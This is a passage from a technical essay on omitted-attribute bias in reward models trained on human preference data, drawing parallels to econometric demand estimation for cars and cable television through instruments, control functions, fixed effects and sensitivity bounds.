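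The paper proves that any set of rewards can fit any set of choice probabilities. For any rewards and attention multipliers a, the default η for each pair can be set to the observed log-odds minus a(R(A) − R(B)). Suppose raters pick A 60% of the time, so the log-odds are about 0.4. With no default, A could be better by 0.4 if raters paid full attention (a = 1), or by 4 if they hardly noticed the difference (a = 0.1). B could even be better by 1, if raters paid full attention and the default favoured A by 1.4. The default makes up the difference here, as average accuracy did in the length example.

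With defaults ruled out, raters' picks show which answer in each pair is better, but not by how much, because a small gap and an unnoticed large one look the same. This ambiguity is a problem for AI safety because a subtle but dangerous flaw creates a large gap that goes unnoticed.

A Bradley-Terry learner ignores differences in attention and can rank options in the wrong order. In the paper's example, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, there are no defaults, and raters find B and C by far the easiest pair to compare. At one setting, they pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. The majority is right about every pair, but the learner ranks B above A because B's large win over C raises B's score, while A's narrow win over C keeps A's score down.

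Differences in attention can create cycles, where the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A don't add up to zero. Under Bradley-Terry, they must add up to zero around this loop and any longer one. The paper tested this on 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous language models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, against an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). This is modest evidence, and pooling votes across prompts and voters could also create cycles. Data without cycles wouldn't be reassuring either, because a consistent liking for familiar formats adds to the score of every answer that has one and so creates no cycles.

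Information other than the picks, such as response times, can separate some of these explanations. The paper also analyses an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, so the true gap in closeness was known. A pick carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the gap, and the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. It is unclear whether response times would be as informative for long chatbot answers, which take time just to read.

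### What a developer would have to know

Return to the learner that estimates a weight of 0.25 on length. Rearranging the formula gives the true weight for each possible weight and correlation of the omitted attribute:

β = 0.25√(1 + γ²(1 − ρ²)) − γρ

Any outside knowledge about γ or ρ narrows the range of β. The weakest useful knowledge is the sign of their product. If raters value accuracy and longer answers are at least as accurate as shorter ones, then γρ is not negative, so the omission cannot have lowered the estimate. The raters' true weight on length, relative to the apparent noise, is then at most 0.25 and may be below zero. If the estimate had been negative, the same knowledge would have shown that the raters do dislike length.

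The restriction is believable for accuracy alone, and experts could check it by grading a sample of answers. But raters also care about organisation, tone and much else that a simple learner leaves out, and the restriction has to hold for the combined effect of everything omitted. For example, long answers might be more accurate but worse organised.

Some developers instead restrict β itself by assuming that length has no value of its own and removing its influence from the reward. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a length correction, leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length. People often prefer thorough explanations, and users sometimes ask for long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a test of two such corrections. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but also lowered overall accuracy in predicting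 preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer.

#### A cap on the omitted attribute

If the correlation is 0.5, the true weight on length stays positive as long as γ, the weight on accuracy, is below about 0.55. A developer who was sure that γ was below this threshold could trust the sign of the estimate, but in the example γ is 2.

Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, develop this kind of argument, called sensitivity analysis, for a wide range of statistical models. For a regression of numerical ratings on length, their bound is

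|bias| ≤ S√(R_Y² · R_D² / (1 − R_D²))

R_D² is the largest share of the variation in length that the omitted attribute could explain. R_Y² is the largest share it could explain of the variation in ratings that length leaves unexplained. S is the standard deviation of that unexplained part of the ratings divided by the standard deviation of length, and it can be computed from the data. In the example, R_D² is 0.25, R_Y² is 0.75 and S is 2, so the bias is at most 1. The regression estimate is 0.5, which puts the true weight between −0.5 and 1.5. The true weight is −0.5, so the bound could not be tighter. An attribute that explained 22% of the variation in length and 22% of the variation in ratings that length leaves unexplained would be enough to bring the true weight down to zero.

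Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend judging what is plausible by comparing the omitted attribute with those already in the data. For instance, a developer could ask whether accuracy is likely to explain more of the ratings than politeness does. For factual questions it probably would, so this comparison would give the developer little reassurance.

Research on preferences between texts also suggests that even a long list of explicit criteria can leave out enough to matter. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models given whole texts with models given only scores on explicit criteria, across 42 tasks such as predicting which papers win prizes. In code, mathematics, journalism and law, explicit criteria could account for at least 85% of the preference that the whole-text models predicted. In humour, creative writing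 and peer review, the figure was between 61% and 85%. These shares are not the same measure as R_Y², and they exclude anything that isn't in the text, such as whether the pharmacy is open.

An older family of methods assumes a limit on how far the omitted attribute can change the odds of an answer having a given feature, such as being long. The limit has to hold for every answer, even extreme ones. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that when the omitted attribute is normally distributed, there may be no finite limit, even if the attribute has little effect on average. Rawat describes versions for sequences of decisions, which subtract the worst effect an unobserved attribute could have from a policy's estimated value. If the weight on length could be anywhere between −0.5 and 1.5, this caution would mean rewarding neither longer nor shorter answers, because any change in length might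 make the answers worse. This would lose the accuracy that longer answers would have brought if the old relation held.

#### Outside variation in length

The strongest remedy is variation in length that is unrelated to accuracy. Developers can create this variation by rewriting answers, which puts them in a better position than most economists. But rewriting can introduce other changes. In *RATE* (2024), a language model told to change one attribute of a text also corrected its typos.

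A harder problem is that raters respond to the accuracy they perceive. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was right, given its explanation. Some of their experiments, with 179 participants, controlled the length of the explanation and the confidence of its wording. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer even when it was no more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, most participants lacked the expertise to check the answers.

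So filler can change the rater's perception of z without changing the facts. If a hundred words of filler raised perceived accuracy by 0.3 units, raters who dislike length would still gain −0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.1 from the padded answer, and they would appear to like length in the experiment. That result would correctly predict which answers they pick. To learn what they think of length apart from its effect on perceived accuracy, a developer would need raters who check the facts, as the rater with the Suez date did.

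## Car prices and unmeasured quality

Economists needed this kind of outside variation to estimate demand for cars, because buyers see quality that is missing from the researcher's data. Well-built cars cost more, so expensive cars sell better than their prices and specifications would suggest, and buyers appear to hardly mind paying more. Price is like length in the hidden-accuracy world, since people dislike it but it comes with something they value.

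The bias can even make demand appear to rise with price. Trajtenberg (1985), in *The Welfare Analysis of Product Innovations with an Application to CT Scanners*, studied how hospitals and clinics chose between computed tomography (CT) scanners. His data included each machine's price, speed, resolution and image reconstruction time. Buyers of whole-body scanners tended to choose machines that cost more than these specifications would predict. The estimated weight on price was positive in every year from 1976 to 1980 and turned negative only in 1981. For head scanners, which were simpler and had been on the market longer, it was negative in all four years he could estimate separately.

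Trajtenberg gives two reasons for the positive weights. The measured attributes don't capture everything that makes a scanner good, and buyers who were unsure how a new machine would perform took a high price as a sign of quality. If buyers judge quality by price, even an accidental price rise would make a machine look better, much as padding can make an answer look more accurate to a rater who doesn't check it.

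Kim and Petrin (2013), in *Tests for Price Endogeneity in Differentiated Product Models*, list studies that found the same kind of bias in products other than scanners: cars, cable television, cereal, yogurt, ketchup, margarine and orange juice.

### One constant per car

Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995), in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, developed what became the standard correction. In its simplest form, the average buyer's utility from car j is

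δ_j = βx_j − αp_j + ξ_j

Here x stands for the measured attributes, such as size and power, and p is the price in thousands of dollars. The weight on price is −α, so a positive α means buyers dislike paying more. The last term, ξ, is the utility from everything the researcher has not measured, written as γz until now. Berry and colleagues count style, prestige and reputation as unmeasured, along with measurable attributes missing from their data. *A Practitioner's Guide to Estimation of Random-Coefficients Logit Models of Demand* (Nevo, 2000) adds promotions that the researcher has no record of.

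Each household's own utility also includes Gumbel noise, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Households can decide not to buy a new car at all, and the researcher sets the average utility of that option to zero. The difficulty is that hidden quality affects sales through a nonlinear formula, whereas the usual corrections for endogeneity need it to be a term that is simply added on. Taking logarithms solves this:

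1. The share of households that buy car j is s_j = exp(δ_j)/(1 + Σ exp(δ_k)), where the sum runs over all cars and the 1 stands for buying nothing. This is the Bradley-Terry formula extended from two options to many.
2. The share that buys nothing is s_0 = 1/(1 + Σ exp(δ_k)).
3. Dividing the first share by the second and taking logarithms gives ln s_j − ln s_0 = δ_j.

The researcher can therefore calculate each car's average utility, δ_j, directly from sales. If 90% of households buy no new car and 0.1% buy a particular model, that model's δ_j is ln(0.001/0.9), or about −6.8. Berry (1994) proposed this inversion of market shares in *Estimating Discrete-Choice Models of Product Differentiation*. δ_j is a fixed effect, a separate number for each product that captures the average effect of all its attributes, measured or not.

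The simple formula has an implausible consequence. If a Yugo, a very cheap car, and a Mercedes had the same market share, a rise in the price of a BMW would send equal numbers of buyers to each. The full model of Berry and colleagues avoids this by letting buyers differ in income and in how much they value each attribute, so that people who give up a BMW tend to choose another car like it. The shares then have no simple inverse. Instead, a computer simulates a population of buyers, predicts each car's share from a first guess at the constants, and updates every constant by the rule

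new δ_j = old δ_j + ln(observed share of j) − ln(predicted share of j)

If the model predicts half of a car's actual share, the update raises the car's constant by ln 2, or about 0.69. This draws simulated buyers away from other cars, so the computer has to repeat the update for every car. Berry and colleagues prove that the process converges to the single set of constants that reproduces the observed shares exactly.

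### Instruments for price

Each constant combines the value of a car's measured attributes, the effect of its price and its hidden quality, so the constants alone do not show how much buyers dislike paying more. An ordinary regression of the constants on attributes and price would be biased, because price is correlated with hidden quality. The researcher therefore needs an instrument for price, which is a variable that shifts the price (relevance). It must also be unrelated to hidden quality and have no direct effect on the car's utility (exclusion).

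To see what each condition does, leave the measured attributes aside, so that δ = −αp + ξ, and call the instrument w. Taking the covariance of w with both sides gives

cov(w, δ) = −α · cov(w, p) + cov(w, ξ)

Exclusion makes the last term zero. Relevance makes cov(w, p) nonzero, so we can divide by it to get the weight on price, cov(w, δ)/cov(w, p). Suppose that, on average, cars with many close rivals cost $2,000 less than cars with few and have constants 0.4 higher. If hidden quality is the same on average in both groups, the weight on price is 0.4/(−2), or −0.2 per thousand dollars.

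Berry and colleagues use the attributes of competing cars as instruments for price. A firm whose car has close substitutes can charge little more than the car costs to make, because buyers would otherwise go elsewhere. A firm whose car has none can charge a higher markup. The size and power of other cars therefore affect a car's price but not its utility, since a buyer gets no benefit from the engine of a car he didn't buy. These attributes also affect the car's sales, but the inversion that recovers the constants already accounts for this, which is another reason to recover them first.

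For each measured attribute, the instruments are the car's own value, the sum of the values for the same firm's other cars, and the sum for rival firms' cars. The two sums are separate because a firm still makes a sale when a buyer switches to another of its models, so competition from its own models affects its prices differently than competition from rivals does.

### The car data

The data cover nearly all models sold in the United States from 1971 to 1990, with one observation for each model in each year. Using the simple formula, Berry and colleagues estimated the weights with and without instruments:

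| | Without instruments | With instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on price, per $1,000 | −0.089 | −0.216 |
| Weight on horsepower relative to the car's mass | −0.121 | 1.965 |
| Weight on having air conditioning as standard | −0.035 | 1.289 |
| Observations with inelastic demand, out of 2,217 | 1,494 | 22 |

Demand is inelastic if a 1% rise in price loses less than 1% of sales. A profit-maximising firm would not keep its price that low, because a higher price would bring in more money from fewer cars. The two counts follow from the formula for the elasticity of demand, which in the simple model is −αp(1 − s) (Campbell, 2025). Each car's share s is tiny, so demand is inelastic whenever the price is below about 1/α. Without instruments this threshold is about $11,200 in 1983 dollars, which is more than most of the cars cost. With instruments it is about $4,600, and only the very cheapest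 cars cost less.

This lets economists use what they know about sellers to reject the estimate without instrumental variables, even if it predicts sales well. The developer in the hidden-accuracy world had no such check.

Correcting the weight on price also changes the other weights. Estimates made without instruments make buyers seem mildly averse to power and air conditioning. Expensive cars tend to have both, so when a regression understates the dislike of high prices, some of that dislike appears as an aversion to these features. Bias in one weight can therefore distort the weights on other attributes, even those that are not themselves a source of bias.

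In the regression without instruments, price and the measured attributes explain only 39% of the variation in the constants, and Berry and colleagues attribute the rest to unmeasured characteristics. In their full model, demand is elastic for all 2,217 observations. Its estimated markups for a sample of 1990 models range from $801 for a Mazda 323 to $10,975 for a BMW 735i, whereas the simple model with instruments gives almost every car a markup between $4,600 and $4,800.

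### When the other attributes are not independent either

The method allows hidden quality to be correlated with price but assumes that it is unrelated to every measured attribute of every car. This is hard to believe, because a firm that gives a car a powerful engine and air conditioning probably gives it better seats as well. Berry and colleagues call the assumption strong and concede that it is correct only if the process that determines the attributes has "very specific properties". In their draft notes *Estimating Price Elasticities in Differentiated Product Demand Models with Endogenous Characteristics*, Ackerberg and Crawford (2007) doubt that more instruments could solve the problem. They find it hard to imagine anything that would change only the measured attributes or only the hidden ones if the same firm chooses both.

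Petrin, Ponder and Seo (2022), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Demand Models*, drop the assumption and re-estimate the model on the original data. They assume instead that firms choose all attributes, including hidden quality, to maximise expected profit. A firm may discover later that it gave a car too much or too little power, but such mistakes must average out and be unrelated to anything the firm knew when it made the choice. The estimation then works like this:

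1. Guess the parameters of demand and invert the market shares to find each car's hidden quality.
2. Infer what each car cost to make from its price, on the assumption that the firm set the most profitable price.
3. Calculate how much the firm's profit would have changed if the car had had slightly more of each attribute. At the true parameters, these numbers are the firm's mistakes.
4. Adjust the guess until the apparent mistakes are unrelated to what the firm knew, such as the attributes of its competitors' cars in the previous year.

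Buyers turn out to be much more sensitive to price than in the original estimates:

| | Elasticity, Berry and colleagues | Elasticity, Petrin and colleagues | Markup, Berry and colleagues | Markup, Petrin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Sentra | −6.3 | −10.8 | $910 | $533 |
| Ford Taurus | −4.0 | −8.2 | $2,679 | $1,364 |
| Lexus LS400 | −3.0 | −4.8 | $9,215 | $5,754 |
| Mean of all cars | −4.1 | −7.8 | $4,052 | $2,394 |
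| Median of all cars | −4.0 | −8.2 | $2,752 | $1,398 |

The average elasticity nearly doubles in absolute value, and the median markup falls by half. With a smaller set of instruments, the average elasticity is −8.5 and the median markup is $1,324.

The new estimates suggest an explanation, because the measured attributes account for 62% of the variation in hidden quality. Cars with more power, more space and air conditioning tend to have more hidden quality, and cars that go further on a dollar of petrol tend to have less. The link with petrol could explain why the average buyer seems to slightly dislike fuel economy in the original results, while buyers clearly like it in the new ones. Petrin and colleagues also find that the part of the price that the original instruments predict rises with hidden quality, so the instruments of Berry and colleagues removed only part of the bias.

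The new method relies on firms being right on average. It would fail if firms based their designs on something that affects profits but that the researchers can't see. It could also fail if redesigning a car is too expensive to do every year. To allow for this, Petrin and colleagues repeated the estimation using only new and substantially changed models, about half of the data, and got similar results. They also report that a study of the Spanish car market using the same approach found elasticities twice as large and markups half as large as the original method gave.

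Data on individual buyers offer another way to relax the assumption that attributes other than price are unrelated to hidden quality. *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium* uses total sales, but *Nonparametric Identification of Differentiated Products Demand Using Micro Data* (2022) shows that with individual choices, researchers can often identify the response to price without that assumption. They still need instruments for price. The method relies on differences between buyers who face the same cars, so a developer who wanted to use it to estimate the weight on length would need many different raters to judge the same responses.

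### A constant for each response

In reward learning, the counterpart of a car's constant is a separate score for each response, estimated from raters' choices rather than from features. This score would include accuracy, tone and everything else the raters noticed. The developer could then regress the scores on length, using an instrument for length.

Each score would need many ratings. Berry and colleagues could treat market shares as almost exact because the shares reflect the choices of about 100 million households. A survey would not have been enough. The Consumer Expenditure Survey, one of the largest public surveys with details of car purchases, recorded roughly 500 new cars a year, while more than 100 models were on sale. Berry and colleagues knew of no study that had used such data to estimate a constant for each model without first merging the models into a few groups, such as small,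 medium and large cars.

Preference datasets usually hold even less, with only one or two judgements of each response. In the common procedure that *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* describes, a user types a query, sees two responses and picks one. After a single pick, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is infinite, because widening the gap always makes the pick more probable. If 100 raters judged the pair and 60 of them picked A, the estimated gap would be 0.41, with a standard error of 0.20. Errors of that size would largely average out in a regression over many responses, so a developer would not need thousands of ratings for each, but one or two are far too few. (Another correction, the control function, needs no constants, because it adds a stand-in for hidden quality to the choice model itself.)

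According to Kim and Petrin, researchers can use fixed effects directly when they observe households choosing repeatedly from the same set of unchanging products. Margarine purchases meet these conditions better than chatbot answers do, so a coarser constant is more practical for chatbots. Nevo describes using one constant per brand to capture part of the hidden quality, and a developer could similarly use one for each language model that wrote responses. This would remove the false link between length and accuracy created by pooling a strong, wordy model with a weak, terse one. It would not help if each model's longer answers are also its more accurate ones. In the car data, adding a constant for each of the 22 firms hardly changed the estimates and made them much less precise.

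A constant also describes only a response that raters have already judged, while a chatbot in use keeps writing new ones. Economists have the same difficulty with new products. In earlier work, Berry and colleagues used their estimates to predict how the 1973 rise in petrol prices would affect the fuel economy of new cars. Their predictions for 1974 and 1975 were almost exact, because the cars on sale had changed little. But the predictions assumed that the attributes of cars stayed the same, so they became markedly worse when manufacturers began to introduce small, fuel-efficient models in 1976, and they deteriorated further over time. Reinforcement learning creates the same situation because it is meant to produce responses unlike those in the data.

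For a new response, the developer has the estimated weights but no constant, so the score is βx. Even if β is exactly right, that score would not reflect a wrong date for the Suez Canal. The corrected weight could also rank answers worse than the biased one does. In the hidden-accuracy world, a developer who used the corrected weight to choose among finished answers would pick the short ones. Longer answers please raters more on average in that world, so the developer would lose 0.5 units of utility for every hundred words of difference in length.

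The corrected weight on length is the right one for deciding whether to pad or trim an answer without changing its accuracy. Economists want the corrected weight on price for a similar reason, because they ask what would happen if a firm changed a car's price but not the car. Training a chatbot can change both length and accuracy, so neither the corrected nor the uncorrected weight is enough to predict whether raters will like the result.

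### What could replace the profit motive

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes instrumental variables as a remedy for reward models that exploit length, bullet points or a confident tone, though the main difficulty is finding an instrument.

The instruments of Berry and colleagues don't carry over to language model answers. A carmaker seeking a profit takes competing cars into account when it sets prices, so rivals' attributes affect the price of its own car. When a language model writes two answers to the same prompt, it normally writes each without access to the other, so the length of one doesn't affect the length of the other. The two lengths may still be correlated because some questions call for longer answers, but this correlation comes from the prompt and doesn't explain why one answer to a given prompt is longer than the other.

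The approach of Petrin and colleagues has a different problem. It works for cars because carmakers know something about what buyers want and lose money if they get it wrong, so their designs contain information about buyers' tastes. Training also optimises a chatbot, but for a reward the developer already has. If training reached the optimum, the chatbot's answers would reveal that reward, including its errors, and the developer would learn nothing more about the raters.

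A developer therefore needs something that changes the length of answers for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. Longer answers take more computing time, so a company might lower the limit on length when its servers are busy, or tell the chatbot to be brief with a random half of its users. Both would be relevant because they change length, but exclusion is doubtful because they can also change accuracy. A lower limit can cut off a calculation before the result, and an instruction to be brief can remove the qualification that made a claim true. Ackerberg and Crawford's objection applies here too, because the same language model produces both the length and the accuracy of an answer.

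This objection holds even when users are chosen at random. Random choice ensures that their answers would otherwise have been as accurate as everyone else's, but the instruction to be brief can still make them less accurate. Suppose it shortens answers by a hundred words and lowers accuracy by 0.1 units, and raters score how much they like each answer. If the true weights are −0.5 per hundred words and 2 per unit of accuracy, the shorter answers gain 0.5 from brevity and lose 0.2 from errors. The instrument would then give a weight on length of −0.3, which is much closer to the true −0.5 than the 0.5 that a regression without an instrument would give. If accuracy fell by more than 0.25 units, the estimate would again have the wrong sign.

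Besides being able to edit finished answers, developers have another advantage over economists. They could have experts grade a sample of the brief and ordinary answers to see whether accuracy had changed, whereas the car researchers had no direct measure of hidden quality. The experts would also have to grade everything else that raters care about and the learner omits, because an instruction to be brief may also make an answer sound curt or leave out an example that raters would have liked.

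## Cable television and two corrections compared

In *Omitted Product Attributes in Discrete Choice Models*, Petrin and Train (2003) applied the control function and fixed effects to the same households, so their results show how much accuracy researchers lose without a constant for each product.

The data record how 11,810 American households in 172 local markets received television in 2001. Each household could choose an antenna, basic cable, premium cable (which adds channels such as HBO) or a satellite dish. Each market had one cable company. The antenna was free and satellite cost the same everywhere, so the researchers had to estimate how households respond to price from differences in cable prices alone. Basic cable cost between $16 and $45 a month, according to the journal version of the study, *A Control Function Approach to Endogeneity in Consumer Choice Models* (Petrin and Train,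 2009). The researchers knew how many channels each company carried and whether it offered pay-per-view, but not how good the programmes were. Better programmes allow a company to charge more, just as better build quality does for cars.

### A stand-in for programme quality

The control function takes two steps:

1. Regress the price of basic cable in each market on the measured attributes and an instrument. Keep the residual μ, which is the actual price minus the predicted one. Do the same for premium cable.
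2. Estimate the choice model with the actual price and add λμ to the utility of each cable option, where λ is one more weight to estimate.

The predicted price depends only on the measured attributes and the instrument, which the method assumes are unrelated to hidden quality, so price can be related to hidden quality only through μ. Among markets with the same μ, prices still differ, but for reasons unrelated to the quality of the programmes.

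Suppose the regression predicts a price of $28 in some town and the company charges $33. Something the regression leaves out, probably good programmes, lets the company charge the extra $5. With the estimates from 2003, a low-income household loses 0.48 units of utility from the extra $5, while the residual adds 0.40. The net loss is only 0.08, so the household seems barely to mind the high price. A model without the residual estimates a loss of 0.10 for every $5 increase, even when the programmes stay the same.

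The method also works in the hidden-accuracy world, where raters have a weight of −0.5 on length and 2 on accuracy. Suppose an instrument explains half of the variation in Δx, and accuracy is related only to the other half, μ. A correlation of 0.5 between length and accuracy then means that Δz = μ + r, where r is unrelated to length and has variance 0.5. The rater's utility difference becomes

−0.5Δx + 2μ + 2r + e

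The last two terms have a combined variance of 3, so a probit learner that includes μ estimates a weight on length of −0.5/√3, or −0.29. Without μ, it estimated +0.25. Including μ restores the sign but not the full size, because r still adds to the apparent noise. The weight is larger in magnitude than the −0.22 for unrelated accuracy because μ accounts for part of the accuracy that would otherwise count as noise. Petrin and Train point out the same change of scale.

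### When a straight line is enough

The term λμ assumes that average hidden quality is linear in the residual μ. This is exact if the two are jointly normal, in which case the part of hidden quality that μ misses is normal noise. Petrin and Train show that the correction can be exact if companies price at cost, or at cost plus a constant markup, and the unobserved part of cost is additive. The correction is only approximate for a monopolist, because the markup depends on demand, which depends on hidden quality in a more complicated way than the residual can fully capture.

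Kim and Petrin simulated 200 markets with 20 purchase decisions each, let sellers set the most profitable price, and repeated this 500 times. The true weight on price was −1. When hidden quality added a fixed amount to costs, the average estimate was −0.51 without the residual and −0.99 with it. When costs rose exponentially with hidden quality, the estimates were −0.63 and −0.81, so the correction removed only about half of the bias.

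The relation between length and accuracy could also be curved. An answer slightly longer than expected may contain an extra fact, while a much longer one may ramble. A developer could allow for this by adding μ² and higher powers to the model. Petrin and Train tried such terms for cable, and the results hardly changed.

### The corrected price response

Without a correction, households with incomes of $50,000 or more appear to like paying more. They make up 56% of the sample. Both corrections turn the weight on price negative for every income group:

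| Household income | Uncorrected | Control function | Fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $25,000 (base) | −0.0202 | −0.0969 | −0.0922 |
| $25,000 to $49,999 | −0.0053 | −0.0819 | −0.0766 |
| $50,000 to $74,999 | +0.0044 | −0.0722 | −0.0649 |
| $75,000 to $99,999 | +0.0067 | −0.0700 | −0.0623 |
| $100,000 and above | +0.0106 | −0.0661 | −0.0569 |

As with cars, the bias affected the weights on other attributes. Households seemed to dislike having more cable channels until Petrin and Train corrected the weight on price. The corrected estimates also imply sensible trade-offs, such as a value of $6 to $9 a month for the option to buy pay-per-view programmes. The uncorrected weights imply a value of $21 for the poorest group and a negative value for the three richest, even though those groups also like the option.

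The own-price elasticities, which give the percentage change in an option's share when its price rises by 1%, are also similar:

| | Control function, 2003 | Control function, 2009 | Fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic cable | −1.18 | −1.08 | −0.97 |
| Premium cable | −2.36 | −1.83 | −2.04 |
| Satellite | −3.79 | −3.77 | −3.59 |

The 2009 version adds random terms for the hidden quality that the residuals do not capture. This changes the base weight on price to −0.1003. For premium cable, the two versions of the control function differ more from each other than either does from fixed effects.

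Both corrections make the estimate of the base weight much less precise. Its standard error rises from 0.0047 to 0.0400 with the control function and 0.0409 with fixed effects. The 95% confidence interval for the control function runs from about −0.175 to −0.019, so it just includes the uncorrected estimate of −0.0202. Adding households from the same towns would improve precision little, because cable prices differ only between markets. Petrin and Train argue that the uncorrected model gives "a false sense of precision", since it treats price as unrelated to hidden quality.

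The two corrected base weights differ by only 0.0047, but their agreement doesn't test whether the instruments are valid. Both methods used the same households and the same instruments. Petrin and Train also show that adding the price residuals to the fixed-effects regression gives the same result as the usual instrumental-variable regression. An invalid instrument would therefore bias both estimates in much the same way. The agreement does show that putting the residual directly into the choice model did little harm here, and Petrin and Train report that other researchers found the same for margarine and DVDs.

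Fixed effects required far more data than the control function. To use them, Petrin and Train kept only markets with at least 30 survey respondents and had to estimate 516 constants, three for each market. The control function works even if every observation has its own price. Petrin and Train give the example of housing data, in which each house sells once or not at all, and most preference data are just as sparse.

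### The same company's prices elsewhere

The instrument for a town's cable price was the average price that the same operator charged in its other markets. Companies such as AT&T and Time Warner owned cable systems across the country. If an operator has high costs everywhere, its prices elsewhere help predict its price in this town. But if the operator also had good programmes or heavy advertising everywhere, its prices elsewhere would be high partly because of the same hidden quality that attracts households here, and the instrument would fail the exclusion condition.

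The choice model includes a separate constant for each of the seven largest operators, which absorbs differences in their average quality. These constants also absorb most of the variation in the instrument, an operator's average price in its other markets, because that average is nearly the same whichever of the operator's towns we leave out. Most of the useful variation must therefore come from smaller operators without constants.

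Petrin and Train tried replacing these prices with the average demographics of each market. They assumed that these averages affect what a company can charge but not what a given household wants. The estimated response to price became stronger, as we would expect if the operators' prices elsewhere reflected hidden quality, but the standard errors are so large that the change is only weak evidence of this. The new instruments could also be invalid, because companies may offer better service in richer towns.

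### The same model's answers elsewhere

Reward learning has a close counterpart to this instrument. If a dataset compares answers from many language models, a developer could predict the length of a model's answer to one prompt from the average length of its answers to other prompts. A model that is wordy on some prompts tends to be wordy on others, so the instrument would be relevant. The developer would regress the difference in length between the two answers in each pair on the difference in these averages, then add the residual to the reward model.

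This instrument fails if wordier models are also more accurate. Let a be the increase in accuracy for each extra hundred words in a model's average answer. If raters gave numerical ratings, the estimated weight on length would be β + γa, which is −0.5 + 2a in the example. The estimate is the correct −0.5 if wordy and terse models are equally accurate. If a is 0.5, the estimate is +0.5, the same as with no correction. If a is 0.8, the estimate is +1.1, so the instrument makes the bias worse.

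Adding a constant for each language model would not fix the instrument because, as with the cable operators, it would leave the instrument almost nothing to explain. If both answers in a pair come from the same model, the difference in average length is practically zero, so the instrument is already useless.

### A random length limit

A developer can avoid relying on differences between models by assigning lengths at random. For example, the developer could include an instruction to write about 100, 200 or 300 words, drawing the number separately for each answer to a prompt. The instruction would explain much of the variation in length, so this correction should lose far less precision than the one for cable prices. But two experiments suggest that the instruction itself would also change the content of the answers.

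In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked an older model, GPT-4o, for biographies of 183 people and changed only the requested length. The share of factual claims that were correct fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The main reason seems to be that the model gives its most reliable facts first and fills the remaining space with less reliable ones. When the researchers put an error into the first sentence, the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before. If running out of reliable facts is the cause, rewording the instruction would not solve the problem.

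In the biographies, accuracy fell by about one percentage point per hundred words. If one unit of accuracy is ten percentage points, a is −0.1, and the random limit would give a weight on length of −0.7 instead of −0.5. This error is modest, and the sign is still correct. But longer biographies also contain more correct facts in total. If raters value the number of correct facts and the learner doesn't represent it, the learned weight on length could instead be too high.

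Length instructions can also change what an answer includes. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) checked investment advice for warnings, such as that investors may lose money. A version of the model trained to write short, plain answers gave these warnings about 22 percentage points less often than the original. When Han asked both versions for the same length, the gap shrank to 3 to 5 points at 400 and 800 characters, with no clear gap at 100 or 200. Brevity therefore seems to explain most of the missing warnings, although Han could not confirm which version had written some of the responses. An instruction seems safer than a hard cut-off, which Han avoided because it would remove warnings at the end of an answer.

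Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, accept that the attributes of an answer change together. They propose using the randomness with which chatbots already write answers. A company would record at least one answer that the chatbot could have given but did not, and its probability relative to the answer given. This can identify the effect of an attribute even when unobserved differences between users affect both what they see and how they respond. But the effect includes everything that normally changes with the attribute in that chatbot's answers. A company could learn whether users would like the longer answers that this chatbot writes, which is useful for choosing an instruction. The effect would not in general equal the raters' weight on length alone, and it could change when the chatbot does.

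Even with a valid instrument, the developer must keep the residual out of the reward used for training. In the hidden-accuracy world, the control function gives a weight of −0.29 on length and 1.15 on the residual. With the assigned length held fixed, a hundred words of padding would raise both length and the residual by one unit and increase the score by about 0.87, far more than the 0.25 under the uncorrected learner. The residual predicts accuracy in the original data, but it stops doing so once training rewards the chatbot for exceeding the assigned length.

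### Testing for an omitted attribute

Kim and Petrin use the same residual to test whether a correction is needed. If price is unrelated to anything the model leaves out, the residual should not help predict choices once the model includes price. The test therefore adds the residual to the model and checks whether its coefficient, λ, differs from zero. In their simulations, the test rejected the hypothesis of no omitted attribute at the 1% level in at least 85% of runs with an omitted attribute and in 1.2% of runs without one.

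On the cable data, the two estimates of λ are 0.0805 and 0.0873, or 1.9 and 2.1 standard errors from zero, which is close to the usual threshold for significance. The improvement in fit is stronger evidence. Adding the two residuals raised the log-likelihood by 25, and a rise of 3 would be enough to reject the model without them at the 5% level. However, that comparison treats households as independent, and those in the same town faced the same cable company.

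For preference data, we can work out what the test detects. Let accuracy rise by a per hundred words when the instrument changes the length, and by b when length changes for other reasons. The predictable part of the rater's utility difference is then

(β + γa)Δx + γ(b − a)μ

The test checks whether a and b differ. With a valid instrument, a is zero, and the test can detect any omitted attribute that raters value and that varies with length. Even with a flawed instrument, such as a random length limit with a = −0.1, the test would still detect the hidden accuracy if b were 1, though the corrected weight would be somewhat wrong. But if accuracy rises with length at the same rate across models as it does within each model, then a equals b, λ is zero, and the learner would pass the test with the wrong sign on length.

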